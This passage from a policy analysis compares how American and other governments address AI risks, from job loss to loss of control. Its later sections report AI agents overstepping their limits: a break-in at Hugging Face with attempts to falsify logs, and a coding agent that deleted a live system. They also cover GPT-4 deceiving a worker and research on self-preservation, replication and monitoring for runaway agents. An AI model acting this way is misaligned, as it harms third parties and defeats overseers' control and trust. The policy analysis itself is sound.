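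State action is a bigger problem for the five factors, which explain federal action better than American government action as a whole. State attorneys general have sued over chatbots, and Massachusetts settled with a student lender in 2025 over its automated loan decisions. California's law on advanced AI covers catastrophic misuse, and three states now make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs. When state action is counted, every risk reaches at least step 4 on the traction scale, and most of the difference between risks disappears. This is partly because the scale gives a duty to fill in a form the same rank as a duty to stop doing harm.

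### Job loss, the hard case

Job loss from AI ought to get onto the government's agenda easily. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 percent of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The country has had a Labor Department since 1913, and unions already speak for the workers at risk.

Officials lack a count of AI job losses that they can trust. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, 21 percent of the total, compared with 54,694 by the same point in 2025. An executive at the firm said that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI too.

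That is a weak indicator, though it seems to be rising. American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so 142,393 in eleven months is under 1 percent of the total. The count also depends on the reasons employers choose to give. A firm with poor sales may blame AI to look modern to investors, and another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

Economists have not settled whether AI is reducing young people's employment either. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little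 exposure to AI, which suggests that AI is not the only cause. Legislators can cite the first study to support action or the third to oppose it.

Many of the measures politicians have proposed would therefore improve the data on how AI affects work. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Another bipartisan pair of senators was asking for better data in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Experts told Roll Call that the biggest change might be in the tasks people do, without mass unemployment.

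New York's experience suggests that asking employers about automation is not enough. In March 2025, the state added a question about it to the form that companies file before mass layoffs. Employers filed hundreds of notices over the next few months, and none answered yes. State legislators have since backed a broader AI Labor Information Act, under which private employers would report how AI affects their workforce. In August 2026, its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

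Other bills would help workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October 2026. Under the bill, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The bill would also cover more kinds of workers. But unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, so it would have to more than double before the longer benefits began.

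Congress has tried tying a benefit to the cause of a job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, created in 1962, paid extra to workers who lost their jobs because of tariff cuts. Workers had to show that the cuts were a major cause, and the government approved no group of workers until 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974. The cause would be harder to prove for a benefit reserved for workers who lose their jobs to AI, because customs officials count imports and there is no similar count for AI.

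A few politicians are trying to establish who is to blame for job losses from AI. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI companies to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. In *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a set of endorsements published by his office, the civil rights leader Al Sharpton argues that companies profiting from AI have an obligation to the workers it displaces. House Democrats had already introduced a bill against what Representative Greg Casar's office calls the threat of AI mass unemployment (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Kelly's argument may catch on, but it requires people to blame a company for selling a useful product to an employer who was free to buy it. Most people do not see that sale as wrongdoing in the way they see making a deepfake.

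Hardly anyone in Congress has proposed limiting an employer's right to replace people with AI. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in their 2023 contract through a strike rather than legislation. Government has mostly treated job loss from AI as ordinary unemployment, which it already has benefits and training programs to address.

Congress was worried enough about automation to create a national commission on it in 1964. By the time the commission reported in 1966, unemployment was below 4 percent and the subject had lost its urgency. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Congress is worried again, but Blake points out that widespread unemployment from AI has not yet appeared. If it never does, the safety-net bills will probably lose their urgency too.

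### What government documents pay attention to

The scores in the table depend on one person's judgement. Researchers have also measured government attention directly, by coding what official documents discuss.

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded 63 strategy documents, about 2,300 pages in all, that the US federal government published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT. He recorded every focusing event, indicator, problem and solution in them, and sorted these by whether they concerned traditional goals, such as economic growth and military strength, or social and ethical goals.

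Almost 96 percent of the focusing events were traditional ones, such as technical advances or moves by rival countries. Only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although wrongful arrests and biased hiring software were already in the news. The most common problem was the need to realise AI's benefits. Ethics appeared in 57 documents but was the main theme in only 12, while innovation was the main theme in 40.

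Schiff offers possible reasons that resemble the mechanisms in the table. Officials wrote more concretely about privacy and bias, for which they imagined a technical fix, than about inequality. Some remedies went beyond what American policymakers would accept, and individual agencies narrowed broad ethical goals to fit their own work. The documents often called for training workers, but almost never for a bigger safety net or redistributive taxes. Federal policy on job loss is much the same today, though senators have now proposed both.

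Schiff did all the coding himself, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. He also studied mainly executive agencies, and legislators' speech might be quite different.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) next examined whether public attention to AI leads politicians' attention or follows it. He compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used a statistical model to estimate the usual weekly pattern of congressional tweets, then tested whether Congress tweeted more in weeks when the public did. A one-standard-deviation rise in public tweeting was associated with about 1.5 extra congressional tweets, a 22 percent increase on a base of 6.7 a week. Surges in congressional tweeting were associated with only 2 percent more public tweeting.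 A second model, which let all three groups influence one another over time, gave similar results.

The effect held for AI in general and for talk of economic innovation. The estimate for ethics was 13 percent, but that could easily have been chance. Members of Congress posted only about two tweets a week on ethics, too few to rule out a modest effect. The result is still some evidence against the idea that public worry about AI's harms reliably leads politicians to respond, and it fits the case of job loss. However, tweeting takes little effort, and Schiff did not test whether attention led to any law.

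The best source for more recent years is a joint project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Researchers had a language model rate how fully each of about 1,000 documents from Georgetown's archive of AI laws, bills and guidance covered 24 types of AI risk. System security and privacy were among the best-covered risks, while economic and cultural devaluation of human work, power centralisation and environmental harm were among the least covered.

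The project has biases, most of which the researchers state themselves. Most of the documents are American, federal and in English, and many are proposals that never became law. The model tends to record coverage wherever a document uses governance language. The researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns against relying on the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model badly misinterpreted the term.

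Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the same ratings for 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. They still list governance failure among the well-covered risks, a finding to ignore. The categories closest to the six risks came out like this:

| Risk | Closest category | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
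|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 39% |
| Biological and cyber misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 43% |
| Discrimination | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 43% |
| Chatbot harm to children | Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 29% |
| Job loss | Inequality and decline in employment quality | 36 | 19% |

Job loss comes last on both measures, as it does in the scoring table, though the author chose the numbers only in the table. Hung and colleagues observe that the gaps tend to occur where a harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. This is close to Stone's view of complex causes.

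The match is rougher for the others. The category that includes deepfakes also covers ordinary scams and plagiarism, and a failed bill counts as much as an executive order. The archive also excludes general laws that don't mention AI. This particularly understates government action on job loss, because unemployment insurance, the main help for laid-off workers, is a general law.

State governments gave job loss much more attention than the federal government did. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from 18 state committees on AI and found that 44 percent raised inequality or worse jobs as a risk, compared with about 5 percent of the federal documents. Only 16 percent of the state reports mentioned cyberattacks or weapons. The gap between the state and federal figures is probably exaggerated, because a committee report on all of AI has more room for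 a passing mention than a narrow federal bill. But states do deal directly with job loss, since they run unemployment insurance and receive layoff notices, and they were the first to make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs.

### Rival explanations

The five factors might be a complicated way of describing something simpler, most obviously company lobbying. Industry advises officials while they are forming their opinions. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outsiders who advised New Jersey's AI committee came from industry and three came from civic groups.

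Lobbying and the five factors predict the same results for the deepfake law and Colorado's discrimination law, so those cases cannot show which explanation is better. Chatbot harm to children is more useful, because the blame is clear but the remedy is expensive. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law requiring safeguards in companion chatbots. The same day he vetoed a stricter bill, opposed by the industry, that could have kept many such chatbots away from children. Sympathetic victims and identifiable companies led to a law against the companies' interests, though lobbying seems to have limited how far it went. The companies also lost a bigger fight in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Neither explanation easily accounts for the lack of a federal law on screening DNA orders, since leading suppliers already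 screen them and agencies understand the practice.

Competition with China explains why Washington avoids limits on powerful models better than it explains why governments acted on some of these six risks and not others. Longer unemployment benefits would not slow an American laboratory, yet Congress has not passed them. The race has not stopped China from regulating software that alters people's faces and voices, which it has done since 2023. Europe, which is well behind both countries in building advanced models, also acted on intimate images while postponing its rules on hiring software. Competition may have contributed to the postponement, but it cannot explain why Europe did not also delay action on intimate images.

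Party control explains discrimination better than the five factors do. Hiring software did not become fairer in January 2025, and the evidence about it did not change. A new president did, and federal enforcement fell away within months. The factors can accommodate this only by saying that the new government accepted a different causal story, which is true but gives the election most of the credit. Party control does worse elsewhere:

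- Colorado's legislature had a Democratic majority when it weakened its own law.
- The FTC's interest in chatbots and children survived the change of president.
- Both parties voted for the deepfake law almost unanimously.
- On job loss, the parties divide over relief, since Wyden's named co-sponsors are all Democrats, but members of both want better data.

A final possible explanation, that governments act on the most serious harms, fits federal action poorly, since that action runs nearly opposite to expert ratings of severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated the same 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasoning. They rated weapons and cyberattacks among the three most severe risks, with a 21 percent chance of catastrophe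 within five years if nothing new was done. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to children's dependence on chatbots, ranked 20th. The experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance of catastrophe even with sensible precautions. Federal action has reached step 4 on chatbot harm, step 3 on weapons and cyber misuse, and step 1 on job loss.

The ratings are opinions, and the threshold for catastrophe, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, was uneven. American employers pay over $11 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so a fall of less than 1 percent in that total would meet the threshold. The ratings therefore do not mean that the experts considered unemployment as bad as a pandemic.

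Likelihood explains government action on AI risks better than severity does. Fake nudes are certain to appear this week, while an AI-assisted plague may never happen, and governments could reasonably deal with the certain harm first. Two cases count against this explanation. Courts and researchers have documented discrimination for years, yet efforts to address it have lost federal support. Biological misuse has produced no known mass attack, but there are already offices, tests and company safeguards to prevent it, because people could picture the attacker and agencies already guarded against him. Biological misuse is therefore the best single case for the five factors over likelihood alone.

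### The charge of hindsight

Theories of this kind are easy to fit to past events, because an issue's rise can be credited to a good causal story and its fall to one that was too complex. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, makes a related criticism of punctuated equilibrium theory, Baumgartner and Jones's account of policy as long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. The idea comes from biology, where Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge used it to describe the fossil record. Shockley argues that in both fields the theory describes the pattern of change without explaining its cause.

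He still thinks the theory has some value, and he suggests adding policy entrepreneurs as the missing cause. Adding them could make the problem of hindsight worse, because after a success it is easy to find someone who worked hard for it and overlook people who worked just as hard for bills that failed.

The same objection applies to the scoring table, because its author knew the outcomes when choosing the scores. A fair test would set its rules in advance and use all 24 risks on the MIT list, since they were not selected for having drawn government action. Two people would score each risk from a description that left out any government response, and publish how often they disagreed. The agency score would count only mandates older than the concern about AI, because creating a new office already counts as a step on the traction scale. Two years later, someone else would record what Congress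 and the agencies had done. The account would fail if the five factors predicted those actions no better than chance, or less well than the experts' severity ratings did.

Some forecasts can go on record without waiting for that study:

- If Congress acts on job loss by the end of 2028, it will require reports or pay for benefits and training. A federal limit on replacing workers with AI, passed while the causes of layoffs were still as hard to separate as they are now, would count against the account.
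- Congress will impose binding duties on companion chatbots used by children before it imposes them on model developers over biological weapons. The experts' severity ratings point the other way. This forecast could easily fail, since the two totals differ by one point and Ted Cruz is already drafting a bill on catastrophic risks.
- Federal enforcement against biased hiring software will not recover without a new scandal or better evidence. If it recovers simply because a Democrat becomes president in 2029, party control was the better explanation all along.

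## What the theories predict for loss-of-control risk, and the record so far

The scoring table left out loss of control. Adding it is difficult, partly because specialists disagree about what counts as loss of control. An official who wants to act on the risk has to choose a definition, and each definition would require different government action.

### What would count as loss of control

Stix and colleagues looked for a common definition of "loss of control" in AI research and in older safety-critical industries, and found none. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal data. AI definitions differ on how capable the system has to be, whether people must lose control of it or only stop overseeing it, and whether they could get control back.

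The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction, rather than as malicious use or a broad social effect such as job loss. An October review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, defines loss of control from the developer's point of view. The table compares these two accounts with three others.

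| Definition | What counts | What government would be responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Preventing a disaster it could not repair afterwards |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Checking that developers look for this danger and reduce it |
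| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | A system disobeys instructions, exceeds its intended scope or resists shutdown, among other things | Estimating the likelihood of a wide range of malfunctions |
| Stix and colleagues (2025) | Three degrees, from an easily contained deviation to human extinction | Different duties at each degree |
| Uuk and colleagues (2026) | Developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system | Checking that developers understand their own products |

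The break-in at Hugging Face was clearly loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the agents went well beyond what OpenAI intended. It did not meet the safety report's definition, because OpenAI could shut the model down once it knew what had happened.

The bill would also cover much smaller accidents. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed badly set permissions. Stix and colleagues fear that without an agreed definition, officials will raise false alarms over such events and then miss the early signs of serious ones.

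Researchers also disagree about gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Uuk and colleagues exclude it from their review. Bollinger and colleagues treat it as a nearer danger than an escaped agent, because it requires no new capability and operators check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful. If they are right, governments would need rules for the employers and public bodies that use AI as well as for the companies that build it.

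### How strong the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of AI models. They sorted the findings by eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

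They judged the evidence for six of the properties "weakly plausible". They rated autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers, "speculative" because the only two studies disagreed. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". That last rating fits poorly with the safety report's finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, although more generous scoring would have raised it to "weakly plausible".

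These labels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. The review covers only models available by mid-2025, and none of the studies scored high on whether its findings would hold in the real world. The Hugging Face attack provided some of the missing real-world evidence, since the agents acted against another company's live systems. On 23 June 2026, sixteen days before the break-in began, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a real incident against which to check their methods for detecting loss of control.

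The review argues that loss of control may always look less well proven than risks with simpler causes, even if it is equally dangerous, because researchers cannot responsibly let a model try to escape in realistic conditions. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand the same standard of proof for every risk, though they warn against taking resources from risks with better evidence. Stone thought complex causes did badly in politics because they offered nobody to blame, and the review suggests that they are also harder to prove.

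### The score in 2023 and in 2026

The table applies the earlier scoring rule to loss of control in the United States in mid-2023 and December 2026. As before, the scores are the author's illustration.

| Factor | Mid-2023 | December 2026 | Reason for the later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 1 | 2 | The public has seen a confirmed victim, Hugging Face |
| Cause | 1 | 1 | Rival accounts still blame the model, the company and the industry's race |
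| Blame | 0 | 1 | People know which company was responsible but dispute how far it was at fault |
| Agency | 0 | 1 | The FTC can act where a company has misled or injured consumers |
| Tool | 0 | 1 | Officials can test models and demand records, but have no accepted safety limit |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** | |

The 2023 score of 1 for "event" is based on tests. That March, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had told an online worker it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A scorer who accepts only the safety report's definition would also give "event" a 1 in 2026, which lowers the total to 5.

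On either total, loss of control ranks below biological misuse and discrimination, which both score 7, and above job loss, which scores 4. The federal government has reached step 3 on the traction scale, voluntary commitment, through the White House accord. This fits the five factors' predictions well. When loss of control is paired with each of the six other risks, four pairs are in the predicted order and two are ties.

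But the step assigned to loss of control is debatable. Chatbot harm got a 4 because the FTC had used its legal powers on chatbot makers. In October the FTC also sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas about security incidents. If those subpoenas also count as step 4, loss of control has moved ahead of cyber and biological misuse despite its lower total, which puts two pairs in the wrong order.

The events of late 2023 are a more serious difficulty, because two governments moved to impose binding duties when the score was close to its lowest. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. His definition of these models included those that could evade human control through deception. In December, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, with duties for the most capable general-purpose models. No AI system had yet caused an incident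 comparable to the one at Hugging Face. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, about fifteen months after it was issued, but the European duties survived.

### Five predictions

The theories in the earlier sections suggest five predictions for loss of control:

| Prediction | Theory behind it |
|---|---|
| Officials will recast the risk as cyber or national security | Wilson: agencies take up the parts of a new problem that resemble their existing work |
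| Soft commitments will come before binding duties | Weaver: officials avoid imposing visible losses, and few voters notice a disaster that never happened |
| Bodies that test will come before bodies that can forbid | Hood: finding things out and changing behaviour need different tools, and governments had little for the second |
| Attention after an event will fade unless the problem has an owner and a ready proposal | Downs on fading interest, with Kingdon and Birkland on prepared solutions |
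| Advocates will turn to states and courts when the national legislature stalls | Baumgartner and Jones: a group that is losing in one venue looks for another |

Anyone writing these predictions in December 2026 already knows much of the record, so the failures deserve more weight than the successes. Six laws, codes and calls provide most of the test:

| Measure | How it treats loss of control | Status |
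|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | One of four systemic risks that developers should assess and reduce | The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. The Code is voluntary. |
| California's SB 53 | Evading control is a form of catastrophic risk, and developers must report loss of control that kills or injures | In force since January 2026 |
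| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with reports due within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Preventing loss of control is a guiding principle | Guidance, revised in September 2025 |
| Senate draft by Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar | A duty to prevent catastrophic harm | Talks at a standstill in late September 2026 |
| UN call from Bridgetown, Barbados | A global framework for AI risk, with independent oversight | A request, made in November 2026 |

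### Recasting the risk as security

American officials have mostly treated loss of control as a security problem. Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of his Super Intelligence Force, and the House off-switch bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, responded by demanding a classified briefing on the testing of advanced models, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Coxon had warned about American companies, but two of Schumer's three subjects concerned foreign rivals or attackers.

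The United Nations provides a smaller example. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, where participants urged support for an international initiative to keep advanced models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he took the subject to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he began with AI in warfare and insisted on human control over the use of force and nuclear weapons. "Control" now mainly meant a commander's control of a weapon, which can be lost even when the software does exactly what its makers intended. He kept some of the earlier meaning, also asking for common ways to test advanced systems and for companies to answer for what they build.

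European law goes against the prediction. The EU's Code lists loss of control separately from cyber offence and from chemical and biological weapons, so a developer cannot deal with it by improving network security. California also separates a model that evades control from one that helps to make a weapon. China is not a clean test, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. China's AI framework comes from its cybersecurity standards committee, yet the first version, in 2024, warned that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans.

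The prediction therefore holds for the United States but not for the European Union. One reason may be that the European Commission placed its AI Office in a department for digital policy, while the American bodies with the most influence over AI in 2026 were security agencies and the White House.

### Soft commitments and binding law

In the United States, the promises did come first. Seven companies made voluntary commitments in July 2023, three months before Biden's order. After Trump revoked the order, the federal government returned to voluntary measures, with a security review of advanced models in early August 2026 and the White House accord in September. eNCA reports that the review's terms were unclear and that industry observers doubted its force.

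Other countries show a similar preference. Most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues studied in twenty jurisdictions are not binding. Three-quarters of the binding laws and rules do not define general-purpose AI, and the definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy papers. China's government can impose rules on its companies quickly and has binding rules on AI-generated content, but it addresses loss of control in a voluntary framework.

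The EU reversed the order, passing its law before it had a voluntary code. Independent experts drafted the Code, which gives companies one way to comply with the AI Act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Weaver's theory would not predict the Act's passage, because the losses were immediate and the benefits uncertain. Kingdon's theory explains it better, since ChatGPT opened a policy window while the bill was still being negotiated. It also helped that the companies facing the largest costs were American and had little electoral influence in Europe.

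California's SB 53 also preceded any major incident. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face attack. Large developers must publish their safety plans and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. But SB 53 doesn't set a safety standard, so its binding duties are less demanding than a limit on what companies may build.

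The rules for reporting incidents are also narrow. A company must report loss of control only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. That clause might apply here, because OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify the records of what they did, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. Before signing New York's RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated wording close to California's, but with a shorter deadline for reports.

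Gomez and colleagues, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither the Californian nor the European regime requires near misses to be reported or allows a case to be escalated on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. Irreversibility is central to the safety report's definition of loss of control and most distinguishes this risk from others. Near misses matter here because they are the only kind of warning people could have before an irreversible disaster.

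### Testers without powers

The prediction holds for Britain and the United States, whose testing institutes still cannot order a company to do anything. Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the summer of 2026 the British institute still had no mandate in law. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas the study covers, but only five have more than one provision in every area.

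The European AI Office is an exception, though it gained the power to fine only in August 2026, more than two years after the Commission set it up. Until then, it worked mostly on guidance and the Code.

The five factors would not have predicted that the United Arab Emirates would go first, yet most of the few prohibitions in the study that concern loss of control come from there. The country hosts no developer of the most advanced models and has had no known incident of its own, so no domestic company would have opposed the rules and no event prompted them. Its prohibitions may have been easy to adopt partly because they are hard to enforce. Schwab and colleagues write that countries in this position govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax".

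American legislators have proposed, but not enacted, a government power to block unsafe AI models. Senate negotiators included it in a September 2026 draft bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Three weeks in September

Coxon's resignation is a good test of the prediction about fading attention, because it came seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack and had no physical consequences. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), a Reuters report, says that lawmakers responded more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, publicly agreed with Coxon. Days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed.

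A proposal was partly ready. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had told Reuters in July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while". Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The optimism lasted about a day:

- On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go.
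- On 15 September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- On 16 September, the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", in the words of Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
- On 29 September, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said their talks had reached a standstill, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported.

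Cruz said he was frustrated and that a committee could now take up the bill only in the session after the election. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Trump signed the White House accord the same day the talks publicly stalled. Officials who wanted to feel that government had dealt with the matter could now point to the accord, and Kingdon said this is one of the ways a policy window closes.

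The negotiators had an outline of a solution but no published text. A week after the resignation, they were still debating whether the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), another Reuters report.

The election calendar is a rival explanation, since the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign. Even a finished bill with an enthusiastic agency behind it probably would not have passed in that time. The FTC's actions are better evidence for the prediction, because it already had a mandate and an investigation under way, and it sent its subpoenas in mid-October, after the Senate had stopped.

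Attention outside Congress did not fade, though Downs might have expected it to. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. The figure covers every kind of concern about AI, so it is weak evidence of attention to loss of control. The UN's scientific panel did raise that risk in June 2026, when it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm "on its own", as well as through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

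In the Bridgetown call, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year, but he will leave office before then. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that his term finishes at the end of December, and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the UN had not yet chosen his successor. Chatham House researchers, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, think global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions. If they are right, the call is mainly useful as a proposal to keep ready for such a crisis.

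### States, courts and Barbados

Advocates of binding rules have used almost every venue open to them. California legislators passed SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed their stronger bill, and New York followed within three months. After the Hugging Face attack, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They cited companies' lack of openness about loss-of-control incidents, asked for mandatory federal standards, and urged Congress to let states go further.

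The timing only partly fits the theory, because California's first attempt came in 2024, before the Senate had tried and failed to write a bill on catastrophic risk. State legislators were responding to years of inaction in Congress and to the large number of AI companies in their state. The prediction is also too narrow, because opponents of regulation move between venues too. Companies that dislike state rules have asked for a single federal rule, and Stan reports that the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws.

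Small countries have also tried a venue that the theory did not predict, the terms on which they buy AI. Barbados buys AI but has no AI developer to regulate. Asked in Bridgetown whether her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that this should be "a condition of the sale". According to allAfrica, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a similar argument in a video message, proposing that companies should have to accept common safety principles to enter a market. One small buyer has little bargaining power over such a company, but a group of large buyers might have considerable power.

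### Is a security agency the wrong owner?

Security agencies have money and attention, but their usual remedies are meant to keep enemies out, by guarding secrets, protecting networks and pressing for limits on exports to rivals. These remedies would not have stopped OpenAI from resuming its test on 7 July, because the danger came from inside the company. Secrecy could also do harm. Other developers can learn from the Hugging Face attack because both companies published long accounts of it, which a classified investigation might have prevented.

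People can also use the security view to argue against any limit on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that emergency regulation would lose "the race to China", eNCA reports. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest between states has a reason to avoid slowing its own companies, whatever their safety record.

Supporters of the security approach can reply that a partial owner of the problem is better than none, and that security agencies have some of the right skills. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as intelligence and computer security. The interviewees had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, since a runaway agent would probably depend on one of them. Signals intelligence agencies already do something similar. Work on misuse also helps because, as Uuk and colleagues point out,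 tests of whether a model can copy itself or manipulate people are relevant to both misuse and loss of control.

The two renamed testing institutes offer some support for this reply. Britain's institute kept working on loss of control, while the American one stopped publishing its safety findings on particular models. A security label therefore does not determine how much work on loss of control continues, and an institute's independence probably matters more.

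An agency that takes charge of only part of a problem does the most harm when it excludes all the others. Security officials could watch for escaped AI agents while California and New York require developers to disclose their plans and incidents, which would cover different parts of the problem. If Congress gave security agencies a narrow mandate and overrode the state laws in the same bill, government could know less about how companies run their tests than it does now.
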